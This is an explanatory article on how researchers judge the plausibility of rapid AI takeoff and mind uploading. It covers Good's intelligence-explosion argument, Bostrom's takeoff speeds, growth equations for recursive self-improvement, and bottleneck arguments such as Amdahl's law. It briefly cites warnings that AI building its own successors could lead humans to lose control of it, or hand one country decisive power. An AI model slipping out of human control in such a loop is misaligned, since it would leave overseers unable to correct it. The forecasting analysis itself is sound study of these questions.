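# How AI Researchers Judge the Plausibility of Rapid AI Takeoff and Mind Uploading

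## What rapid takeoff and mind uploading mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning that it is far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual field. A rapid takeoff lasts at most a few years. Mind uploading is copying a person's mind into a computer by simulating their brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as the brain would. Neither has happened. The argument for a takeoff dates from the 1960s and concerns AI research itself. Uploading is largely a problem for neuroscience, though much of the writing about it comes from people interested in AI.

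### Good's argument

The case for a takeoff starts with the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine far surpasses every human, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than humans can.
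4. Those machines are better designers in their turn, so the process repeats and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century, in a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. That forecast was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it.

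*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of the subject, points out that Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit. This repetition is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Repetition alone does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor designs one 5 percent better than itself, and the percentage gain keeps halving. The loop could then run forever without producing a machine even 22 percent better than the first. The essay therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" for every version of the loop, whether it explodes, only speeds up progress by some multiple, or fizzles out.

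Step 1 is stronger than it needs to be, because a machine that was excellent at AI research could start the same loop even if it was mediocre at law and poetry. Current discussion therefore centres on AI R&D automation, meaning AI that does some or all of the research and engineering that improves AI.

### Takeoff speeds

Nothing in Good's four steps fixes how long the process takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sorted takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, also sets out the equation behind Bostrom's reasoning:

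rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the point after which most of the effort comes from the AI itself the crossover. If effort from then on is proportional to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate. Bostrom expected effort to rise, first because human-level AI would attract money and people, and later because the AI would contribute its own work. He expected recalcitrance, if anything, to fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

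The guide's author did not find this convincing and saw the weak point as coming before the crossover. Bostrom's argument requires that a project improving quickly at human level either explode at once or already be close to the crossover. One participant in the reading group objected that effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time without those projects coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of their own improvement.

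Later writers kept the words "slow" and "fast" but changed the time spans. On the forum LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* page, a "hard", or fast, takeoff can take minutes, days or months. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, describes the classic fast view as vastly superhuman AI within months of the full automation of AI research. On what she calls the slow view, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years, which Bostrom would have classed as moderate. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano instead measures speed by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Even that would be unprecedented, since a doubling takes about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth.

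The researcher Tom Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his estimate that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He estimated that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

One reason to measure takeoff in months is that the loop includes delays. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a new leading AI system takes about three months, although improvements made after training take much less time. Filling data centres with a new generation of chips takes many months, and building chip factories takes years. However, a textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, still follows the older usage, in which a fast takeoff lasts perhaps days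 or even hours. An expert who rejects "fast takeoff" may therefore be rejecting a takeoff within hours, but not one that takes two years.

### Three separate claims

The view that a rapid takeoff is likely usually combines three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

The first claim is that AI will automate AI R&D. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that many of the researchers interviewed pictured this happening gradually. AI tools first make human researchers faster, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally carry out complete research cycles alone. The last stage had not arrived by August 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing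 infrastructure. In the newsletter *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated at least a 60 percent chance that AI R&D with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. This forecast does not cover how quickly AI would improve afterwards.

The second claim is that progress in AI would then accelerate. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the initial speed-up from replacing human researchers with AI from any acceleration after it. A company might run so many automated researchers that it made several years' progress in one year, then slow down again as improvements became harder to find. By their definition, the initial jump alone could count as an intelligence explosion if it were large enough. Field and colleagues read their interviewees a stricter definition, in which each AI builds the next one faster and better than the last time, and past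 a certain point the process needs no human intervention. So two researchers who expect much the same events can disagree about whether an "intelligence explosion" is coming.

The third claim is that the world outside the laboratories would change quickly too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade looks likely even on conservative assumptions. Whether this follows from the second claim depends partly on how much of the loop is physical. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms and data produce all the progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. On the fast view, as Cotra describes it, batteries, materials and spacecraft would barely improve during this period, then improve enormously within months, weeks or even days.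 On the slow view she describes, the loop cannot get going until machines also do the physical work of making chips and chip-making equipment. She suspects that most people sceptical of extreme risks from AI expect neither, and think automated science would speed research up modestly or just keep it from stagnating.

The speed of takeoff matters for military power and for human control of AI. Planned Obsolescence notes that if a six-month lead in AI meant a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on all the others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk that humans lose control of it. Both risks are much smaller if the first claim is true and the other two are false.

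### Whole-brain emulation

Uploading requires whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Making one would take three steps.

The first step in mind uploading is to scan the brain. The scan has to record the nerve cells (neurons) and their connections, which neuroscientists map as a connectome, and perhaps chemical details as well, at whatever resolution turns out to matter. The second step is to turn the scan into a model by tracing each cell through the images and giving every cell and connection a rule for how it responds to signals. An image of a connection does not directly show how strongly it acts or how it changes when the animal learns. The third step is to run the model on a computer, with some substitute for the senses and something for its outputs to control, such as a simulated body.

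Whether an emulation behaves like the original is a technical question that experiments can, in principle, answer. A researcher can put an animal and its emulation in the same situation and compare what they do. For a human emulation, the comparison would also cover memories, skills and temperament. A bad match would show that there was an error but not necessarily where, since a detail missing from the scan and a wrong rule in the model could produce the same odd behaviour.

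Whether the copy is the same person is a separate question. An emulation that passed every test would remember the original's childhood and sincerely say that it was that person. It would say so whether or not it was right, so its testimony does not settle the question. If the scan left the original alive, or if someone started two copies from the same scan, the resulting people would lead different lives, and it is hard to see how they could all be one person. Someone who thinks that a person consists of memories and character may reply that everything worth caring about survives in each copy, while someone who thinks that a person is a particular living body will answer that the original died, or stayed behind, and that somebody new now has the memories. More detailed scans would not show which view is right. Whether an emulation would be conscious at all is a further question.

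The term "mind uploading" usually covers both the emulation of a person and the claim that the person survives in the emulation. A neuroscientist can think emulation is feasible without accepting that the person would survive.

### Why the two scenarios appear together

In an essay presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence. He called the event "the Singularity" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the human era might end within a month or two of it, or a day or two, and he cited a work of fiction, Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, for a picture of change within hours.

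In his essay, Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human intellect. As the best outcome one could hope for, he imagines humans becoming their own successors and living as long as the universe allows. He argues that a mind that lived that long would have to grow, and he asks what fellow-feeling it could have with the soul it once was. He also expects that pieces of a self could be copied and merged. The essay thus includes both runaway intelligence and copied minds, but it does not mention brain scanning or emulation, or otherwise explain how anyone would make a copy. Later fiction filled this gap, as in the 2014 film *Transcendence*, where a dying AI researcher becomes an upload and then improves himself.

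Rapid takeoff and mind uploading are also connected outside fiction. A working emulation of a human being would be a human-level machine, and its owner could copy it, run it faster or edit it. Bostrom thought that improvement would probably get easier once such emulations existed, because it would require changing software rather than expensive scanning. Speed alone might not achieve much. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years would arrive at any human insight. Uploading may also depend on AI. Cotra lists whole-brain emulation among the technologies that superintelligent AI might create soon after a fast takeoff, so someone who expects uploading this century may expect it only because they expect superintelligence first.

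Both scenarios assume that a mind, or at least intelligence, does not need living tissue. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop on thinking machines where participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological hardware but disagreed about how much hardware a mind would need. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the shortfall could have been as large as a factor of ten billion. This uncertainty weakens the case for emulation more than the case for AI, because emulation has to reproduce what neurons do, while AI may reach the same abilities by other means.

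### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody has observed a rapid AI takeoff or a human mind upload, so all the evidence on their plausibility is indirect, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to different claims.

Growth models are equations that relate the rate of AI progress to the level AI has already reached. They show what would follow from given assumptions, and which quantities determine whether progress explodes or fizzles out. In some of them, AI capability becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen; modellers expect the equation to stop fitting reality before then. Measurements of AI systems' performance on research tasks are the most direct test of the first claim, because they are evidence about existing systems. They provide less evidence about acceleration after full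 automation, since no one has yet observed full automation.

Surveys measure how common an opinion is in a group, though the answers depend heavily on how the question defines human-level AI. Interviews reveal more about people's reasons but are less reliable for estimating how many people share them. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, seven of them found through literature searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion". People who publish on a subject or agree to an hour-long interview about it are not a random sample of their field.

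Engineering analyses of brain emulation estimate how much scanning, storage and computing it would need, depending on which details of the brain matter. These estimates can show that a requirement is impossible to meet, but not which details matter. Researchers can find that out for worms, flies and mice by comparing a simulated nervous system with a living one. Even if emulation worked for a fly, the same methods might not work for a human brain, which has far more cells.

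Experts also comment on particular films and written scenarios. A scientist who calls a plot absurd may be objecting to the dates, the physics or the villain, and may still think the underlying idea is sound.

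## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Many models of recursive self-improvement come down to one differential equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A measures AI capability, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the initial pace. The exponent r describes the feedback, or how much faster AI improves once it is better at improving AI.

When r equals 1, AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. When r is between 0 and 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate of progress. A still rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence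 Explosions*, calls this singular growth.

For example, suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 0.693 a year, which makes A double every year when r equals 1. Small differences in r then lead to very different futures:

| r | First doubling | Each later doubling | A reaches 1,000 | A reaches 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 12.9 months | takes 15% longer than the last | after 21.5 years | after 107 years |
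| 1 | 12 months | takes as long as the last | after 10 years | after 20 years |
| 1.3 | 10.8 months | takes 19% less time than the last | after 4.2 years | after 4.7 years |

With r at 1.3, A becomes infinite after 4.8 years, about a month after it passes a million. But the three curves are hard to tell apart at first. After one year, A is about 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2.

Such an equation can still fit the years before the asymptote, much as exponential growth often describes the start of a process that later levels off. Ord points to the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's equations also have a vertical asymptote. Population growth has since slowed, so the asymptote was wrong as a forecast, but the equations still fit a very long stretch of the past.

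### Where the exponent comes from

The equation leaves open why r should have one value and not another. Ord derives it from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model, technology improves according to

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The other two symbols stand for two ways in which research disappoints.

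The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work, such as when two teams pursue the same idea, and for the time large groups spend on coordination. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A halves every time A quadruples. Growth in Jones's model is always slower than exponential when the workforce is fixed. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to exponential growth in the number of people.

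Automated research changes this because the workforce no longer depends on births and training. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of research labour is therefore the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, everything in front of A is constant, so the equation has the same form as the first one, with r = 1 + λ − β. Fixing C also isolates software, which Davidson and colleagues treat as the classic version of the feedback loop.

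When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies research output by 2^λ, but each further percentage gain becomes 2^β times harder. Growth accelerates if the first effect is larger, so r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, r is 1.3, the explosive case in the table. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.7, r is 0.8, and growth slows.

### Eth and Davidson's test

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the same contest with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so that the same hardware can run two systems. If each further doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the second requires six papers, which two systems write in three months, and the third requires 18, which four systems write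 in four and a half months, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the software's efficiency becomes infinite in the model after eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling requires less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of systems doubles each time.

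Eth and Davidson apply this to the real world by defining a number for how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. They also write it as r, but it is not the exponent in the growth equation, so "research returns" is a less confusing name. Progress accelerates if research returns are above 1 and fizzles if they are below 1.

This test gives the same result as Ord's. Suppose the research workforce grows by a steady percentage each year. In Jones's equation, A eventually grows at λ/β times the workforce's growth rate. Total research effort to date grows at the same rate as the workforce, so each doubling of it produces λ/β doublings of software. Research returns therefore equal λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

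The returns and Ord's r still measure different things. Returns of 2 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.5, or from λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Ord's r is 1.5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second, which makes for a slower explosion. A forecaster who knows only the returns can tell whether growth will explode but not how fast, because the speed also depends on how much work researchers duplicate.

Economists can estimate research returns from human research, without waiting for AI to automate the job. To do so, they need to know how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown.

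For the first of these, Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given result has fallen. OpenAI found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Rougher studies found doublings every four to six months for translation and every 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, the research group Epoch estimated a doubling every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to 14 months. That estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run. An informal analysis found that the price of running a language model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on about six months, roughly midway between the two language-model estimates.

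Research effort is harder to measure. Epoch used the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in and estimated returns for several areas of computing. Eth and Davidson added a very rough calculation for algorithms in general, comparing a median improvement of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. The last column below converts each estimate into Ord's exponent, assuming that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

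| Field | Research returns | Ord's r, if λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 1.75 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant entry. Its uncertainty range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes both outcomes. They also mention a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch that suggested returns at least as high for language models.

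Better training methods combine with improvements made after training and techniques for running models faster, which Eth and Davidson think might raise returns by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to cheaper versions of old ones, might raise them by another factor of two. These adjustments bring their estimate to between 1 and 4. However, all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger experiments. To allow for constant hardware, they lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2.

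These adjustments matter more than the measurements. The reduction for constant hardware roughly halves the estimate, so applying it alone lowers the image-recognition figure from 1.4 to 0.7, and progress slows down. Getting back above 1 requires at least part of the upward adjustments, which nobody has measured directly. Most of the studies also measured the compute needed to train AI systems, whereas the number of AI researchers a data centre can run depends on how much compute each one uses while running.

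In the worked example, with λ = 1, returns of 0.5 would give r = 0, and A would grow linearly, taking more than 1,400 years to reach 1,000. Returns of 2 would give r = 1.5, and A would become infinite in less than three years. Eth and Davidson's best-guess range for returns includes both values. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research, hardware stays constant and people do not intervene to prevent it. They gave this estimate reluctantly, in a footnote, because they did not want readers to anchor on it.

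The form of the model is also uncertain. Eth and Davidson assume that each doubling of total research effort keeps producing the same number of doublings of software. They support this by citing technologies such as solar panels and transistors, whose costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production. However, this pattern relates cost to production rather than software to research. They say this assumption is one of the more likely places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

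### How fast and how large

Full automation could cause a large initial jump in speed. Eth and Davidson expected that within a few years the computing power needed to train a leading AI system would be enough to run millions of copies of it. If each copy matched a top human researcher, software efficiency might double every month or two instead of every six months. But the first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The jump would then come later, as the cost of running them fell.

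Progress after the jump depends on research returns. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If returns are 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If returns are 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in this slowing case, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson compare with the recent yearly progress of leading AI systems from software, hardware and spending combined. The slowdown would also begin when AI was already good enough to do AI research.

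Returns of exactly 1 seem unlikely to occur by chance, but Eth and Davidson describe one way growth could stay close to exponential. People might slow AI development when it seemed to be accelerating out of control and speed it up when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

An explosion could not last forever with a fixed number of chips. As software approached the best that the hardware allowed, returns would fall, and progress would start slowing once they dropped below 1. The size of the explosion therefore depends on how much software could still improve after the first AI systems able to automate AI research. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that the limit is close. They argue that humans are merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and that training the first such AI systems would probably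 take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden ran a simulation many times with different values for the initial jump in speed, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. They guessed that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the effect of growth in computing power.

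The distance to the limits is the weakest part of this estimate. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the results. When a reader objected that the simulation used too narrow a range, one of the two replied that this was a fair criticism. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The 20 percent figure is less secure than the 60 percent figure because it depends more on the distance to the limits.

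### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this results from writing the feedback as a power of A. With a different function in place of A^r, growth can be faster than exponential without a vertical asymptote.

His main example is

dA/dt = kA log A

In this example, k is again 0.693 and the logarithm is natural. A starts at 2 because at 1 its logarithm is zero and it would not grow. A then squares itself every year, rising to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and reaches about 4.3 billion after five years. This growth overtakes every exponential, but A is finite at every date.

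Growth has an asymptote if A would reach infinity in a finite time. If f(A) is the rate of progress at level A, a small gain at that level takes time proportional to 1/f(A), so the total time is given by the integral of 1/f(A) over all levels. This integral is finite when f(A) is A^1.3 but infinite when it is A log A, because 1/(A log A) shrinks too slowly as A grows.

Such a function could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slightly as the community grew, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Ord admits this possibility is narrow, because duplicated work or harder ideas could easily cancel such a small advantage. He thinks the time it takes to go round the loop makes this kind of growth much more likely.

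### Generation time

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in A immediately helped to produce the next one. Real AI development moves in steps, because someone has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of each step the generation time.

If every generation takes the same time, there can be no asymptote, no matter how much each generation improves on the last, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. To reach infinity by a given date, the loop has to run infinitely many times before then, so the generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite.

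Suppose that the first generation takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, then 1.5, and that each doubles A. After four generations and 22.5 months, A has risen from 1 to 16. If the generation time keeps halving, the remaining generations all fit into the next month and a half, and A becomes infinite at month 24. Now suppose that no generation can take less than one month, perhaps because training and testing cannot go any faster. The fifth generation then takes one month instead of about three weeks, and each later generation also takes one month. A is 32 at month 24, keeps doubling every month, and reaches about 131,000 at month 36.

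With a floor of one month per generation, A no longer has an asymptote, but it can still grow about 4,000-fold a year if each generation doubles it. If each generation improved A by only 10 percent, the same floor would allow about threefold growth a year.

The idea of shrinking generations goes back to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. He imagined that AI could provide all the labour behind Moore's law, the trend of computing speeds doubling every couple of years. Each doubling of speed would make these AIs work twice as fast and so halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. In reality, each new generation of chips has required more research labour and capital than the last, and takes time to manufacture.

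Ord proves that growth in such a loop has a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A eventually passes every finite level. If the generation times fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., their total is infinite, so there is no asymptote even if each generation multiplies A by an enormous number. If the times fall only slightly faster, the total can be finite, and then even small, shrinking gains per generation can produce an asymptote.

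Rising percentage growth over a limited period does not establish that an explosion is coming. Suppose that A grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. In the standard equation, this pattern would mean that r was above 1 and that growth had an asymptote. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows faster than exponentially and remains finite at every date. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on how the loop behaves at all later levels of A, so data from a limited period can be evidence for or against an explosion but cannot confirm it or rule it out.

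Eth and Davidson concluded that the time needed to train new systems would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent one. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could make the next run three times shorter and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. If the first training run took two months and each later one took 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75 percent, they would fit into eight months. Efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to increase capability, so software accelerates less than it otherwise would. Davidson separately estimated that the need to retrain would make the path from the first fully automated AI research to superhuman AI between one and three times as long.

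Ord agrees that generation times could fall substantially but thinks it highly unlikely that they could approach zero. An AI system can already rewrite the software around itself, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, but the gains probably run out quickly if the underlying model never changes. Improving pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

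He therefore considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and A grows exponentially at their pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generations get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generations reach their minimum length. Growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase.
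4. A approaches some limit and levels off.

The limit in the last phase may be lower than the highest possible intelligence, because the hardware, the type of algorithm, the training data or a weakness in the first system could stall the process.

Eth and Davidson do not claim that training times could shrink forever. The speed of a takeoff depends on how low the floor on training times is and how much each generation gains before the curve levels off. Ord does not claim that a floor would make progress safe, and he proposes that leading AI companies be required to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training on tasks with checkable answers. He also notes that the scale of the curve can matter more than its shape. If AI made all research ten times faster, with no further feedback, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade.

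These models mostly leave out two possible limits on AI-driven research. Experiments may need ever more computing power, and a few steps that AI cannot speed up may limit the speed of the whole process, as Amdahl's law describes for computer programs.

### What A measures

The discussion so far treats A as a number that can double. Doubling is easy to define for efficiency, because software that does the same work with half the computing power is twice as efficient. Ord points out that a model built on this measure strictly speaking describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. If A rises from 1 to 1,000, the same chips can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each as good as the first but not necessarily capable of ideas that the first could not have had.

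Ord treats the efficiency model as something like a lower bound on what might happen, because the AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more than making them more efficient. However, a thousandfold rise in efficiency does not show that the resulting AI is superintelligent, since a very large number of competent researchers might still all be stuck on the same problem.

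Eth and Davidson count a new ability as a doubling of software if it raises the total output of AI labour as much as doubling efficiency would. This works as a definition, but applying it requires knowing how large an efficiency gain would match a given gain in ability, and their factor of two for new abilities is a guess at that.

Another problem with measuring intelligence directly is that even if everyone agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide by how much. Chess computers, for example, have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is a logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same computers have improved exponentially when measured by the odds themselves. Neither scale is the correct one, so a claim that AI is improving exponentially, or faster, can depend on the choice of scale.

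Whether there is an asymptote depends much less on the choice of measure. If one measure becomes infinite at a certain date, its logarithm does too. The exception is when one of two measures has a ceiling. For example, the average time an AI system works before making a mistake becomes infinite on the day it stops making mistakes, but its reliability only reaches 100 percent. Ord thinks that the time horizon, a popular measure based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be unable to learn from a few examples or think of something new.

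Efficiency may have the same limitation. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord suggests that performance might level off where no such check exists, however much computing power the system has. AI could then be far ahead of humans in some fields and behind them in others, even after an explosion in efficiency has ended.

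## Bottleneck arguments against a rapid takeoff, and the replies

The growth models treat AI research as a single activity that goes faster when more or better AI researchers do it. But research is a series of different tasks, and it takes chips and time as well as thought. Most arguments against a rapid takeoff are based on a task, or something else research depends on, that automated researchers could not speed up.

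### Tasks that stay slow

Suppose a research project takes 90 days of coding and analysis and 10 days of something AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish. If AI does the coding and analysis 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9 days, making it about nine times faster. If coding and analysis had taken only 50 of the 100 days, the project would still take 50.5 days, making it only about twice as fast.

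This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl formulated for programs that run on several processors. If p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the work that takes up a fraction p of a project's time becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of less than 1/(1 − p), however large s is. That limit is 10 when p is 90 percent and 2 when p is 50 percent. When p is 90 percent, increasing s from 100 to 1,000 raises the project's speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9.

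The law is a useful check on figures about AI coding. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026. But if writing code took up a quarter of a research project, doing all of it instantly would make the project only a third faster.

The same arithmetic applies to the software the research improves. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that an algorithm consists of many processes, such as search and storage. If nine-tenths of them can get faster and the rest cannot, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this to produce "growth spurts". AI is likely to be better at improving some parts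 of model training than others, so progress could accelerate while the easy parts still account for much of the cost, then stall once the difficult parts account for nearly all of it. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of low-level code already runs at 50 percent efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

The best reply is that the slow share may shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the share of tasks that only humans can do as shrinking by a fixed percentage each time AI technology improves by 1 percent. If that percentage is also 1, the share halves whenever the technology doubles, and the ceiling on the speed-up rises from 10 to 20 and then to 40. If it is 0.1, a doubling removes only about 7 percent of the remaining human tasks, and the ceiling barely rises. Nobody knows which value is closer to the truth. Chan and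 colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they say data are lacking on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

Amdahl's law limits how much partial automation can achieve, and it makes a slow start more likely. It is a weaker argument against a rapid takeoff once AI can do all the tasks.

### Experiments that need chips

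An AI that could do every research task would still need computing power to test its ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed. How much this slows progress depends on whether good thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists measure how easily compute can replace researchers with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and a laboratory responds by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, while below 1 they are complements, and the scarce input limits total output.

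A standard formula turns the elasticity, σ, into a forecast. With equal weights on compute, K, and research labour, L, the pace of progress is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

All three quantities start at 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. If K stays at 1, Y stays below (½)^(1/ρ), however many researchers there are or however fast they think.

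| Elasticity | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The first row is Amdahl's law again, with half of the work sped up. Researchers at Epoch based their case against a software intelligence explosion on an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient.

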